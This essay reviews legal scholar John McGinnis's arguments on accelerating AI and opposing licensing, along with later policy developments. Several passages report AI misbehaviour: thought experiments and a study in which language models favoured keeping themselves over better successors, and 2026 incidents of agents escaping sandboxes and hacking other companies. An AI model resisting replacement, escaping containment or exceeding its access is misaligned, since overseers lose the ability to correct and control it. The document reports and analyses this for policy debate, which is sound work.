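# John O. McGinnis on artificial intelligence since 2014

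## What was McGinnis's case for accelerating AI before ChatGPT?

John O. McGinnis is an American legal scholar who holds the George C. Dix chair in constitutional law at Northwestern University. According to Northwestern Law's *John O. McGinnis*, he held a post in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel from 1987 to 1991, and his books include *Accelerating Democracy* (2013), on technology and government. He treats AI mainly as a problem of public policy and is not a computer scientist. Since 2014 he has written about it mostly in short essays for Law & Liberty, an online magazine where he is a contributing editor, according to The Daily Economy's *John O. McGinnis*. The magazine covers law and politics from the standpoint of classical liberalism, which favors individual freedom and limited government. Liberty Fund, a private educational foundation, provides the magazine, according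 to its *About* page.

McGinnis first argued for accelerating AI in April 2010, more than twelve years before OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. He returned to the argument in 2014 and 2017 to answer public warnings by the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. He argues that government should help AI develop faster, by clearing legal obstacles or paying for research, and he thinks this is also the safest course. He uses "strong AI" to mean machine intelligence that equals or exceeds human intelligence in general, not only at single tasks. He calls AI "friendly" if it does not endanger humans and "malevolent" if it would harm them or seek power over them.

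### The 2010 essay

McGinnis (2010) published *Accelerating AI* in the online companion to his university's law review, when few legal scholars were interested in AI. He began by arguing that strong AI was plausible. He thought it required three things. First, thinking must not depend on the material that does it, so that a computer could in principle do what a brain does (philosophers call this functionalism). Second, hardware must become powerful enough. McGinnis extrapolated Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every eighteen months to two years, and expected computers to match the raw capacity of a human brain between 2025 and 2030. Third, programmers must write the software, which he admitted was daunting, though he found chess programs and self-driving cars encouraging. He argued that lawyers and policymakers should take the prospect of strong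 AI seriously, but did not claim to have proved that it would come.

The policy argument then runs as follows:

1. The fear that strong AI will turn on humanity is exaggerated, because it assumes that machines will share human motives.
2. The fear of robot weapons is exaggerated too, because robots may well make war less destructive.
3. A ban or heavy regulation would not stop AI. It would hand the advantage to the worst states.
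4. AI can help a society judge the risks and benefits of other fast-moving technologies.
5. Government should therefore support civilian research into friendly AI.

In arguing against bans, McGinnis was responding to Bill Joy, formerly chief technologist of Sun Microsystems, who had called in 2000 for "relinquishment", the abandonment of technologies that could lead to strong AI. McGinnis replied that no country would give up a technology so central to its defense, and that if the United States did, rogue states would have more reason to develop it. He thought a treaty would also fail, since diplomats had been unable to talk Iran and North Korea out of their nuclear programs, and a bomb at least requires substantial infrastructure, whereas AI research "can be done in a garage". Joy had also suggested that scientists swear a kind of Hippocratic oath. McGinnis thought that many would refuse,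 that governments and private industry would tempt others to break it, and that even willing scientists could not tell in advance which discoveries would lead to strong AI.

McGinnis's garage example does not fit today's largest AI projects. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a single Chinese data center that cost $6.4 billion and has the computing capacity of about 81,000 H100 chips, a standard Nvidia processor for AI. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimated the site's size partly from satellite images. An inspector could find such a site but could not see from above what runs inside it. McGinnis limited his claim to "current technology and current geopolitics", so he was not wrong about 2010. But his technical objection to a treaty is now much weaker for the largest projects, so his case against one depends more on his political objection that rival states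 would never agree.

McGinnis gave three reasons for welcoming robots on the battlefield. They are less vulnerable than soldiers to chemical and biological weapons. An army that risks only machines is freer to use stun guns and other non-lethal force. Robots would also favor technologically advanced countries, above all the United States, which is a benefit only if American power on the whole keeps the peace, as he believes it does.

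McGinnis's less familiar premise was that AI could help people judge other technologies. He argued that biotechnology and nanotechnology were moving faster than governments could assess them. AI, unlike those technologies, can also help with the assessment by sorting data, generating hypotheses and simulating consequences. It could therefore serve as a "fire alarm" for dangers that humans would overlook, and calm unfounded fears that would otherwise block useful inventions. He conceded that this holds only as long as AI stays beneficent, so the premise supports acceleration only if he is also right about hostile machines.

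McGinnis proposed that government fund friendly AI through research grants, modeled on those of the National Institutes of Health, the American agency that funds medical research. He argued that officials do not know enough to write requirements for a friendly AI project, and that nobody has defined the end product clearly enough to offer a prize for it. Panels of computer scientists and cognitive scientists would review proposals and choose those that both advance AI and include safeguards. The program would start with a small budget and grow once it had shown that it advanced friendly AI. McGinnis borrowed much of his picture of friendly AI from the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a research organization, but disagreed with it about public funding. The institute seemed to him to want government to stay out, while he thought friendly AI needed public support to develop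 faster than less friendly versions.

So the grants had to fund capability as well as safety. Friendly systems can help contain the others only if they keep a head start in computing power. This sets the plan apart from AI safety research that aims only to make existing systems do what people intend, or to detect when they do not. McGinnis doubted that a prize would work because government could not define success, yet he made the program's growth depend on proof of success. Reviewers can recognize a promising proposal without a definition, but Congress would find it harder to decide whether to multiply the budget without one.

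### The replies to Hawking and Musk

By 2014 more famous people were issuing warnings. Hawking had suggested that creating superhuman machine intelligence might be the biggest event in human history and also the last, and Musk had compared strong AI to a demon. McGinnis responded to both in Law & Liberty's *Should We Fear Our Machine Overlords?*, calling the threat overblown. He repeated his evolutionary argument from 2010. Animals that put their own welfare first left more descendants, and humans inherited their self-regard. AI need not develop this way, he argued, so nobody should assume that it will share the human urge to escape constraints and take power.

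He allowed two exceptions. Developers might bring the selective pressure back by breeding AI through competition, in "a kind of tournament of creation". Cyborgs, humans who merge with machines, could be malevolent because they would keep a human will to power.

McGinnis's 2010 list included the tournament but not the cyborgs, and it had two entries that he dropped from the 2014 post. The first was that a will to power might emerge, unplanned, from some line of research. The second was indifference: a machine without malice might harm people while solving a problem because it was not programmed to care about them. McGinnis had called indifference the greatest problem with AI that lacks human motives, but "much more easily cured" than malice, since programmers could make a system weigh human values. Its omission in 2014 is unfortunate because the main reply to his evolution argument starts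 from indifferent machines.

He wrote that research would go on whatever governments did, because money and military power were at stake, so the only defense was to build beneficent AI that could help forestall the malevolent kind. He now saw a role for companies in this. He thought Google, which had bought the AI company DeepMind that year and set up an advisory board on AI dangers, had the incentives and resources to make research as safe as possible. Government, he said, should make sure its scientific grants encouraged friendly AI.

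Three years later Musk told a meeting of American governors that AI was the "biggest risk we face as a civilization" and asked them to back regulatory bodies. McGinnis replied in Law & Liberty's *Accelerate Rather than Regulate Artificial Intelligence* that federal and state governments should accelerate AI instead of regulating it. He agreed with Musk about the pace of progress. IBM's Watson had beaten the best players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and Google's AlphaGo had just beaten the world's best Go player after learning from millions of games instead of following programmed strategies.

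Others dismissed Musk's warning for nearly opposite reasons. In *Apocalyptomania*, the philosopher Don Howard argued that AI would remain specialized because the market demanded nothing else and nobody was trying to build a universal system. General-purpose language models have since undercut that forecast. McGinnis's forecast has held up much better, so his case has to be judged on his two other claims, about what machines will seek and what China will do.

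### Power without evolution

McGinnis's claim that AI need not seek power does follow if AI has no evolutionary past. But "overblown" is a judgment about likelihood, and to support it he would have to rule out other sources of power-seeking. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had described one that doesn't depend on evolution before the 2010 essay appeared. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI of any design will tend to protect itself and acquire resources unless its designers counteract the tendency. His example, in the transcript of a 2008 conference talk, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It can't play if it is switched off, so its goal gives it a reason to prevent that. More energy and matter would help it play more, so it also has a reason to take them, regardless of who gets hurt.

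The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence. Like McGinnis, he warns against reading human motives into machines. An AI's motives, he says, could be far less human than a space alien's, since the alien would at least have evolved. But he argues that certain intermediate aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Survival is one such aim, because even an agent that doesn't value its own existence has a reason to survive in order to achieve its goals. One can therefore accept everything McGinnis says about evolution and still expect a capable machine to resist shutdown. To avoid that conclusion, McGinnis needs his claim about indifference, that programmers can reliably make an AI weigh human welfare, and he gave that claim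 only a few sentences in 2010.

McGinnis could cite critics of instrumental convergence. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues that showing "power would help this agent" is far from showing "this agent will pursue power", and even farther from showing "this agent will pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity". Agents have many goals at once. Money would serve most of Thorstad's aims, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. An argument for catastrophe has to show that AI systems would lack any such competing concern, and he finds that neither the informal arguments nor the mathematical theorems offered so far do this.

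Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses a formal model to reach a middle position. The model's agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events toward one of a finite set of outcomes, always taking the path with the highest expected utility. To represent ignorance about the agent's goals, Tarsney draws its utility function at random from a distribution that favors no outcome in advance and rules out no assignment of utilities. Roughly, an aim is convergent if most such draws make it rational to pursue that aim. Power is convergent in this sense under several definitions of power. But in many situations the agent's options can't be ranked by power without knowing what the agent wants, and the result yields no predictions in those cases. It is most predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. This is awkward for McGinnis,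 who plans to give one family of AI systems a lasting lead over all the others, because if the safeguards in those systems failed, they would be the agents most likely to justify the worry about power-seeking.

Most participants in this debate imagined machines that get their goals from a programmer or a reward signal. Today's language models learn first from an enormous body of text written by humans, so they might inherit evolved human motives even though they did not evolve themselves. Bostrom had noted a similar possibility for an AI made from a human template, such as an emulated brain, and McGinnis's cyborgs rest on the same idea. Thorstad thinks learning from human text makes models safer, because the text also teaches moral understanding. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and then asked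 whether it would give every living human tumors to speed up the research. It said no and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence of how a model would act, since developers train their models to give good answers to such questions.

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, designed an experiment around that difficulty. They gave 23 models 1,000 invented decisions about whether to replace a deployed AI system with a newer one, rather than asking the models whether they wanted to survive. The newer system scored higher on standard tests, by about 2 percentage points on average and never by more than 5. Each model faced every decision twice with identical scores, once as the deployed system and once as its proposed successor. The self-preservation rate is the share of decisions in which the model recommended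 keeping the old system when it played the old one, and replacing it when it played the new one. A model that judged by the scores alone would have a rate near zero.

Thirteen of the 23 models exceeded 40 percent. The lowest rate was 3.5 percent, for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the highest was 77.7 percent, for a version of Grok 4 Fast from Musk's company xAI. In the deployed role, models with high rates often brought up switching costs and risks that the scenario did not mention, but in the successor's role they dismissed the same costs. When the researchers explicitly told one of the worst models, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-Instruct, to accept replacement, its rate fell from 76.6 to 32.1 percent. They also had models judge the same cases as outsiders, and these verdicts generally matched those from the successor's role, so the distortion came mainly from the deployed role. When the scores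 were very close, however, outsiders often kept the old system too, which is reasonable caution.

The cause of the pattern is less clear. Migliarini and colleagues connect it with instrumental convergence, but some of their results fit that poorly. On Bostrom's account, better reasoners should be quicker to recognize that survival is useful, but in the experiment more reasoning lowered the rate. The rate for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b fell from 69.8 percent at its low reasoning setting to 37.9 percent at its high one. The rate also did not follow general capability. A model that simply plays its assigned part, as an employee might defend his job, would behave much like this, and human text is full of such people. Some reasoning models may also have recognized the test and adjusted their answers.

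None of this amounts to a bid for power, since the scenarios were stylized and the models could only recommend for or against an upgrade. But on either explanation, systems that natural selection did not make showed a kind of partiality that McGinnis attributed to natural selection. The Claude result partly supports him, since it suggests that training can remove most of the tendency, much as he said of indifference in 2010. However, in a more realistic version of the test, the same model accepted replacement by nearly any challenger, including weaker ones, so it may have learned to defer rather than to weigh the evidence.

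### The race with China

McGinnis wrote in 2017 that an American slowdown would only let other countries advance faster and, since armed forces now depend on AI, would cost the United States its military edge. This argument does not depend on what goals machines have. He feared that China might pull ahead even without American regulation, because a country of its size generates more of the data that trains modern AI and its universities lean more toward the sciences. He thought the United States had better top universities and a freer society. He therefore proposed granting permanent residence (a green card), after security vetting, to anyone with a Ph.D. from a bona fide university and to any student admitted to an American doctoral program in computer science. He also wanted the government to speed up its grants for friendly AI.

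China has not pulled ahead, and its main constraint has been chips rather than data. Advanced AI chips need a special kind of fast memory. Epoch AI estimates that the supply available to Nvidia in 2026 is 73 times that of Huawei, its main Chinese rival, and that Nvidia gets nearly three times as much computing out of each gigabyte. Together, these figures imply a gap in computing output of roughly 200 to 1. By 2028, Epoch AI expects the memory gap to shrink to 11 to 1 but Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte to grow to 9 to 1, leaving an output gap of about 100 to 1. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* similarly finds that even if Huawei made a hundred times as many AI chips by 2027, it would not reach half of Nvidia's output.

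The gap between the models themselves is far smaller. Chinese laboratories make the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, so the gap between open and closed models is a rough guide to China's distance from the frontier, though Chinese companies keep some of their models closed. Epoch AI puts the lag at four months on average since January 2026, on an index that combines many benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, since developers can't train a model on questions they haven't seen.

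These numbers support McGinnis on one point. If Chinese developers are within a year of the frontier with a small fraction of the chips, the United States could lose its lead by pausing alone for a year. That assumes the Chinese would keep up their pace, which is open to doubt. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Nathan Lambert argues that it is too simple to say China will surely catch up, and thinks the long-run course of open models depends more on economics than on ability.

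The numbers support his remedy less well. Part of the American lead in computing comes from government export controls on advanced chips. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that if the United States sold China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 at the earliest. McGinnis did not discuss export controls in 2017. He presented a choice between accelerating AI and regulating it, and a rule that restricts American companies to keep the country ahead does not clearly fit either option.

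He also wanted the United States to win because he thought less free societies were more likely to produce malevolent AI, since their researchers face less criticism. He offered no evidence for this, and the results of the self-preservation experiment don't support it. American companies made the models with the highest and lowest self-preservation rates. The three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek fell in between, at 40 to 49 percent, while two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B differed by more than 40 percentage points. Self-preservation is a crude measure of malevolence, but on this measure, how a developer trains a model seems to matter much more than the country it works in.

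## Why did he oppose licensing AI developers after ChatGPT?

McGinnis wrote two essays on AI for Law & Liberty in the first half of 2023, which the link site RealClearBooks listed on January 27 and June 2. The first, *What Humanity Adds*, is his earliest known response to ChatGPT and is mostly about what law schools should teach. He had asked the chatbot to defend *Citizens United*, the 2010 Supreme Court decision on campaign spending. He thought four of its five arguments were excellent but noticed that it misstated the ruling. He expected such systems to keep improving, so he wanted schools to prepare lawyers for work that would be hard for machines, such as fast-changing fields of law, the facts of individual cases, negotiation and persuading juries.

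He worried that white-collar workers would need constant retraining, and that voters would demand a guaranteed income, which he thought would discourage work. He wrote nothing there about licensing or AI safety, but he did observe that machines had no conscience, since ChatGPT "did not blush" when it invented citations. Four months later he argued that a machine without a conscience was not a great danger.

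### Altman's proposal

At a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on May 16, 2023, Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses which rules they would adopt if they were in charge. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wanted a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the license. He also wanted models to pass tests before release, including one for whether a model can copy itself and escape onto other computers. Independent experts would audit the results.

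Altman thought the easiest threshold would be the computing power that goes into a model. He preferred a list of dangerous capabilities, which would be more accurate but harder to write. Startups, individual researchers and open-source developers below the threshold would work under lighter rules. Altman said the models of 2023 did not need a licensing agency, but he wanted one for the more powerful systems he expected on the way to artificial general intelligence, which is roughly what McGinnis calls strong AI.

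The other witnesses were Gary Marcus, an AI researcher, and Christina Montgomery of IBM. Marcus supported an agency and wanted a safety review like the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) conducts for medicines. Montgomery preferred rules for particular uses of AI and thought existing agencies could enforce many of them.

### The case against a license

McGinnis replied in Law & Liberty's *AI's Future* that a licensing agency would make Americans less safe. He argued that investors would hesitate to back a company that might fail to get a license, so fewer companies would enter the field. He acknowledged that Altman's license would cover only work "on a significant scale", but he then argued as if it would cover everyone. A startup that builds on another company's model, or trains a small one, would not have to apply unless it grew past that threshold. His objection therefore applies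 only to the few startups that might challenge leaders such as OpenAI, because they would have to raise a great deal of money before knowing whether the agency would approve them.

McGinnis also warned of regulatory capture, in which companies gain influence over their regulator and use it against competitors. He expected OpenAI and other established firms to handle the bureaucracy better than startups and to lobby it to suppress them. Altman's testimony gives this some support. When Senator Cory Booker asked about concentration in the industry, Altman said that relatively few companies would be able to build the most advanced models. He saw dangers in this, but also the benefit of having fewer companies to watch. A regulator that shares this preference for fewer companies has little reason to license more. But IBM's testimony shows that not all established companies wanted an agency, and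 a high threshold for licensing would put the direct costs on the largest developers.

McGinnis also objected to official discretion. He described licensing as an application of the precautionary principle, which requires innovators to show that something is harmless even when the evidence of harm is speculative. He argued that nobody can know what a new AI system will do before it exists, and that ChatGPT had surprised even its creators. This is a good objection to a license that developers need before they start work, but a poor one to Altman's tests, which would take place after a developer has built the model and can measure what it does.

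He also argued that officials would be too cautious. They get blamed for approving a harmful product but rarely for blocking a useful one, because "our political radar does not register a company's absence". Critics of the FDA have long said the same about new drugs. A capability threshold does not solve this problem, although it limits how many decisions officials can get wrong.

McGinnis also argued that any agency would struggle to write its rules, because a detailed code would soon be out of date and a vague ban on unsafe research would let officials stop almost anything. The agency would also find it hard to hire experts at government salaries. Tests for specific dangers, if well chosen, would partly solve the rule-writing problem, since developers can run them in advance and an agency can update them. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked Altman which capabilities should count, Altman suggested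 the ability to help create new biological agents, which evaluators can test for, and the ability to influence a person's behavior or beliefs. Almost any chatbot can influence people to some degree, so the second threshold would give officials the discretion that McGinnis feared.

McGinnis also argued that slowing the industry would deprive society of AI's benefits. He credited AI with speeding up Covid vaccines and treatments and with making remote life possible during the pandemic, and he hoped it would help with climate change and asteroids. The Covid example is fairly weak. Remote work depended much more on ordinary software and fast internet connections than on AI, and a license for the most capable general models would not have covered most specialized medical tools. His argument would be stronger today, when general models themselves do scientific work.

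Finally, he repeated his warning that rival countries would gain if America slowed down. The week after the hearing, according to the law firm Pillsbury, OpenAI called for an international authority that could inspect the most capable systems and require audits. McGinnis thought such a body would do even worse than the International Atomic Energy Agency, because AI research would be harder for inspectors to verify than nuclear research. The size of today's data centers weakens this argument for the largest projects, as it does his garage argument of 2010.

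### The threat he thought could wait

McGinnis admitted that existing law did not cover the risk that AI would escape human control and destroy or dominate humanity. He gave two reasons for not regulating that risk yet. First, he thought the threat implausible. He repeated that a will to power comes from evolution, and he now also dismissed the danger from AI that is indifferent to humans. He wrote that a machine that wiped out humanity by blundering would have failed to understand the context of its task, and that a superintelligence could hardly be so ignorant.

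This confuses not caring what people want with not knowing it. Omohundro's chess robot might know that people want the electricity it takes, and take it anyway. Bostrom's 2012 paper argues more generally that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. McGinnis was closer to this view in 2010, when he thought that programmers would have to make a machine weigh human values. In 2023 he seemed to expect that intelligence alone would make it do so.

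His second reason was that the threat was not imminent. He argued that regulators could not yet know how it would arise, so they should wait until they knew more. That was a reasonable position in June 2023, but more is known now. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain them, and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, notes that Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute also disclosed serious containment failures that summer. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's models had hacked into other companies three times.

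These incidents make it hard to keep calling the risks "inherently speculative", as McGinnis did in 2023. His own argument for waiting implies that the question of licensing should be reopened once such evidence exists. But the incidents were far from a threat to humanity, and they do not prove that licensing would work. A rule that applies only at release would do little about an agent that escapes during a developer's own tests.

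### What he proposed instead

McGinnis wanted government to rely on existing kinds of law. Privacy law could apply to AI, and courts could hold its owners liable for discrimination it facilitates. Companies could suggest best practices, which he thought would be imperfect but better than government rules because insiders know more. AI could also counter AI, for example by spotting disinformation other programs generate.

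Liability works best when there is an identifiable victim and a defendant who can pay, so it suits discrimination much better than loss of control, which he admitted existing law did not cover. His trust in industry best practices is consistent with his warning about lobbying, because a company can ignore its rivals' advice but not a licensing agency's refusal.

In *AI's Future*, McGinnis does not call for publicly funded research into friendly AI, as he had in 2010, 2014 and 2017. The hearing was an obvious occasion to do so, since Marcus had asked the senators to fund AI safety research and complained that the popular choice was to fund bigger models. McGinnis did not respond to this. He did not withdraw the proposal either, and an essay against a licensing agency did not have to include it. Still, the omission fits his new view of indifference. If a sufficiently intelligent machine will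 understand what people want and act accordingly, there is much less need for friendly AI research.

McGinnis kept only one idea from his 2010 plan, that good AI can restrain bad AI. He now left that task to the market, and his only example was disinformation detectors.

### What the law became

Congress did not create the agency Altman proposed. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, bars the use of its provisions on frontier models to create a mandatory license. It sets up a voluntary review, mainly of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to help decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, whom the government helps choose.

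Some officials had earlier compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press, which is close to what Marcus had asked for. Trump declined to sign an earlier draft in May. PBS reported that he told reporters he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China, and McGinnis opposes licenses for the same reason.

The review soon looked less voluntary. On June 12 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and by July 8 the administration had approved a broad release. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that these steps amount to licensing without a statute. The center is a progressive think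 tank and a persistent critic of Trump, but its account of the GPT-5.6 launch rests on OpenAI's announcement.

The administration went over the finished framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others in August but did not publish it. It was still unpublished on October 13, when Adam Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that it was unclear which models it covered. Conner also wrote the center's analysis, so the two are not independent judgments. In late September the White House announced a further order on "super intelligence" and an accord with the industry. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

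McGinnis appears to have published nothing about the June order or the state laws on frontier models, so his 2023 arguments are the only guide to what he might think of them. His objection to discretion applies fully to the federal review, because developers outside the chosen group cannot read the framework and the NSA sets the threshold in secret. A licensing statute could at least require published criteria and allow court appeals. An informal system may be worse in this respect, by McGinnis's own standard, than the formal one he opposed.

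His prediction about incumbents has been less accurate. A startup that has not seen the framework is at a disadvantage, as he would expect. But the best-known targets of official discretion so far have been Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading companies. Altman also drew attention to the delay of GPT-5.6 by announcing it as "bad news", and the approval came within two weeks. An unknown company could not count on the same attention, so McGinnis's point about officials and blame still holds for newcomers.

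The states took a different approach. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). Illinois has passed a similar law that also requires annual independent audits from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). Altman proposed such audits in 2023 along with a license, which Illinois does not require.

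Most of McGinnis's objections do not apply to these laws. Developers who have to publish or report information do not need advance permission, so investors need not fear a refusal and officials cannot block a product out of caution. New York's revenue threshold exempts startups, including those that train powerful models before they earn much. But the laws single out AI, which conflicts with his preference for existing legal frameworks. LawAI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* contrasts laws like SB 53 with those that apply to everyone. His complaint that detailed rules go out of date could also apply to the audits, depending on what auditors have to check. However, he wanted regulators to wait until they knew more about how AI could become dangerous, and incident reports are one of the few ways they can find out.

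## What does he say about federal AI policy and the Constitution?

McGinnis attacked a proposal in 2023, but by the summer of 2025 the federal government had an AI policy he admired, and he explained why in *America's Bet on AI* (2025), an essay for Law & Liberty. The policy consisted of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, with more than ninety proposed measures, and three executive orders that Trump signed on July 23, 2025. McGinnis called AI the most important trend of the age and expected it to change human life more than anything since the Industrial Revolution. "If the bet pays off", he wrote, people may remember the three orders as the most important executive orders in the history of the government's relation with science.

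The bet was that AI would keep the United States ahead of China, a point McGinnis had argued since 2010, and make its economy grow much faster. Much faster growth depends on how quickly AI takes over ordinary work, which he also forecast.

### How long agents can work alone

McGinnis expected the next gains to come from AI agents, systems that carry out a series of tasks toward a goal and correct their own mistakes. He proposed to measure them by how long they can work competently without interruption. He put this at a few minutes in mid-2024, enough to sort e-mail or draft a little code, and at twenty to thirty minutes a year later, the time ChatGPT's research tool needed to produce a memo. He predicted several hours by 2026–27, when an agent might redesign a software module. He expected days or even weeks by the end of the decade, when an agent might conceive a research project, run simulations,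 write the article and submit it for peer review.

The best-known measurements instead rate models by how long tasks take humans. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, timed human experts on a set of mostly software tasks. It then estimated the task length at which a model's success rate fell to 50 percent. That length was about 50 minutes for the best model of March 2025, and it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. At that pace, it would reach a little under seven hours by December 2026.

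Progress has been faster than that. The best models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

McGinnis's forecast was too cautious if measured in human working time, since agents reached the lower end of his range for 2030 about three years early. His own measure is harder to score, because an agent may do a day's human work in an hour or run for a week and achieve nothing. His research example also requires more than the tests do, because conceiving a project is not a well-specified task and a 50 percent success rate is hardly competent autonomy.

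### Growth as the way out of debt

McGinnis's economic argument starts from the federal budget. He put the national debt at about 120 percent of GDP and the annual deficit at about 6 percent. The Republicans had just renewed Trump's tax cuts and added more without matching savings, and the Democrats had added spending when last in power. Neither party would reform middle-class entitlements or raise taxes on anyone below the top 2 percent. He concluded that "the only solution is sharply increased economic growth", and that AI was its most plausible source because, like electricity, it can make almost any work more efficient. He imagined faster medical diagnoses, businesses that need fewer staff for routine tasks, and lawyers who only revise what AI has drafted.

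He did not say how much growth this would take, but it can be estimated from his figures. If the deficit stays at 6 percent of GDP, next year's debt ratio is this year's ratio divided by 1 + *g*, plus 6 points, where *g* is the growth rate of GDP in current dollars. Starting from 120 percent, the ratio holds steady if *g* is about 5.3 percent. If inflation and real growth each run at 2 percent, *g* is only about 4 percent, so AI would have to add about 1.3 percentage points every year. The 120 percent includes debt the government owes to its own trust funds. Without it, the ratio is about 100 percent, and AI would have to add about 2.4 points, because the same growth rate takes fewer points off a smaller ratio.

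AI has added far less so far. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (November 2026) estimated that building data centers had raised American GDP by only about 0.3 percent in total, because most of the money goes to imports. The accompanying stock market boom brings the gain to about 0.6 percent. That is less than half of what McGinnis needs from AI in a single year, even on the more favorable calculation. The gain also comes from construction and the stock market, while McGinnis's argument depends on higher productivity. Furman calls the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large".

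The comparison with electricity gives McGinnis a partial defense. In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, the economic historian Paul David (1990) found that American factories gained little from electric power until the 1920s, some four decades after the first central power stations, because owners first had to redesign the factories around it. Weak figures in 2026 therefore do not rule out large gains later. But the debt grows in the meantime, and an aging population raises the deficit.

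Faster growth might also help the budget less than he assumed. The government raises most of its revenue from individual income and payroll taxes, so growth that comes from employing fewer people would bring in less than growth that raises pay. Higher pay would also raise spending, because Social Security ties new retirees' benefits to average wages. His medical example is more promising, since health programs account for much of the expected rise in spending.

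McGinnis repeated the argument a few months later in the Modern CTO podcast episode *Why We Need the Rich for Democracy & Tech Progress*, shortly before his book *Why Democracy Needs the Rich* came out in February 2026. He called AI policy by far the administration's most important policy. He said his views of Trump were mixed, but that someone who preferred Trump's AI policy might have reason to support him for that reason alone.

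### Permits, exports and neutral models

The first of the three orders speeds up federal permits for data centers, partly by exempting them from some environmental reviews. TechRepublic's *Trump Exec Order Mandates No 'Woke' AI in Government* reported that it also opens federal land to them. McGinnis liked the order because it relied more on deregulation than on subsidy. He argued that AI was so promising that capital markets would supply all the money it needed, and that "the roadblock is government regulation". On the podcast he added that people do not invest in something they think the government will shut down, so lighter regulation encourages investment without costing the Treasury anything.

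This is a change of emphasis from 2010, when his plan for acceleration consisted mainly of research grants. He was right that private money would come, since Furman ranks the data-center boom among the largest peacetime investment booms in American history. But regulation is only one obstacle, and faster permits do not fix a shortage of memory chips. According to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (November 2026), the International Energy Agency blames delays in grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment.

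Some of the opposition is also local, and a federal permitting order does not override local zoning. McGinnis predicted on the podcast that the left would use electricity bills to constrain data centers. Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* that on November 3, 2026, voters sided against the industry in nearly all of 41 local measures in ten states.

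The administration was also more open to subsidies than McGinnis suggested. The permitting order directed the Commerce Department to offer qualifying projects financial support, which could include loans, grants and tax incentives. McGinnis himself described the second order as authorizing the Commerce and State Departments to finance exports of complete AI packages to allies, including chips, models, software and security tools. He supported this for strategic reasons, and argued that an American AI network would hold allies together against China as NATO and trade agreements had held the West together in the Cold War. He quoted Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who wanted a coalition of democracies to offer the rest of the world the benefits of AI if it stopped competing with them.

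The plan works only if allies trust American companies to keep supplying them. That trust must have suffered in June 2026, when the Commerce Department's export controls ended public access to two of Anthropic's models.

The third order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", concerns the models that federal agencies buy. AGORA's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025) summarizes its two requirements as truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers, though the order allows exceptions for national security systems. As an example of the problem, McGinnis cited Google's Gemini, which had responded to a request for pictures of the Founding Fathers with pictures of a multiracial group.

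McGinnis does not discuss loss of control or AI safety research in the essay, although the plan he praises includes such research. One heading in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* calls for investment in "AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs", or finding out how models work inside and making them controllable and reliable. Another calls for an "AI Evaluations Ecosystem". According to the law firm O'Melveny, the plan also recommends that a center in the Commerce Department assess American and foreign systems for security risks, including cyberattacks and help with chemical or biological weapons. McGinnis had asked the government to support friendly AI in 2010, 2014 and 2017, and the 2025 plan proposed something close to that.

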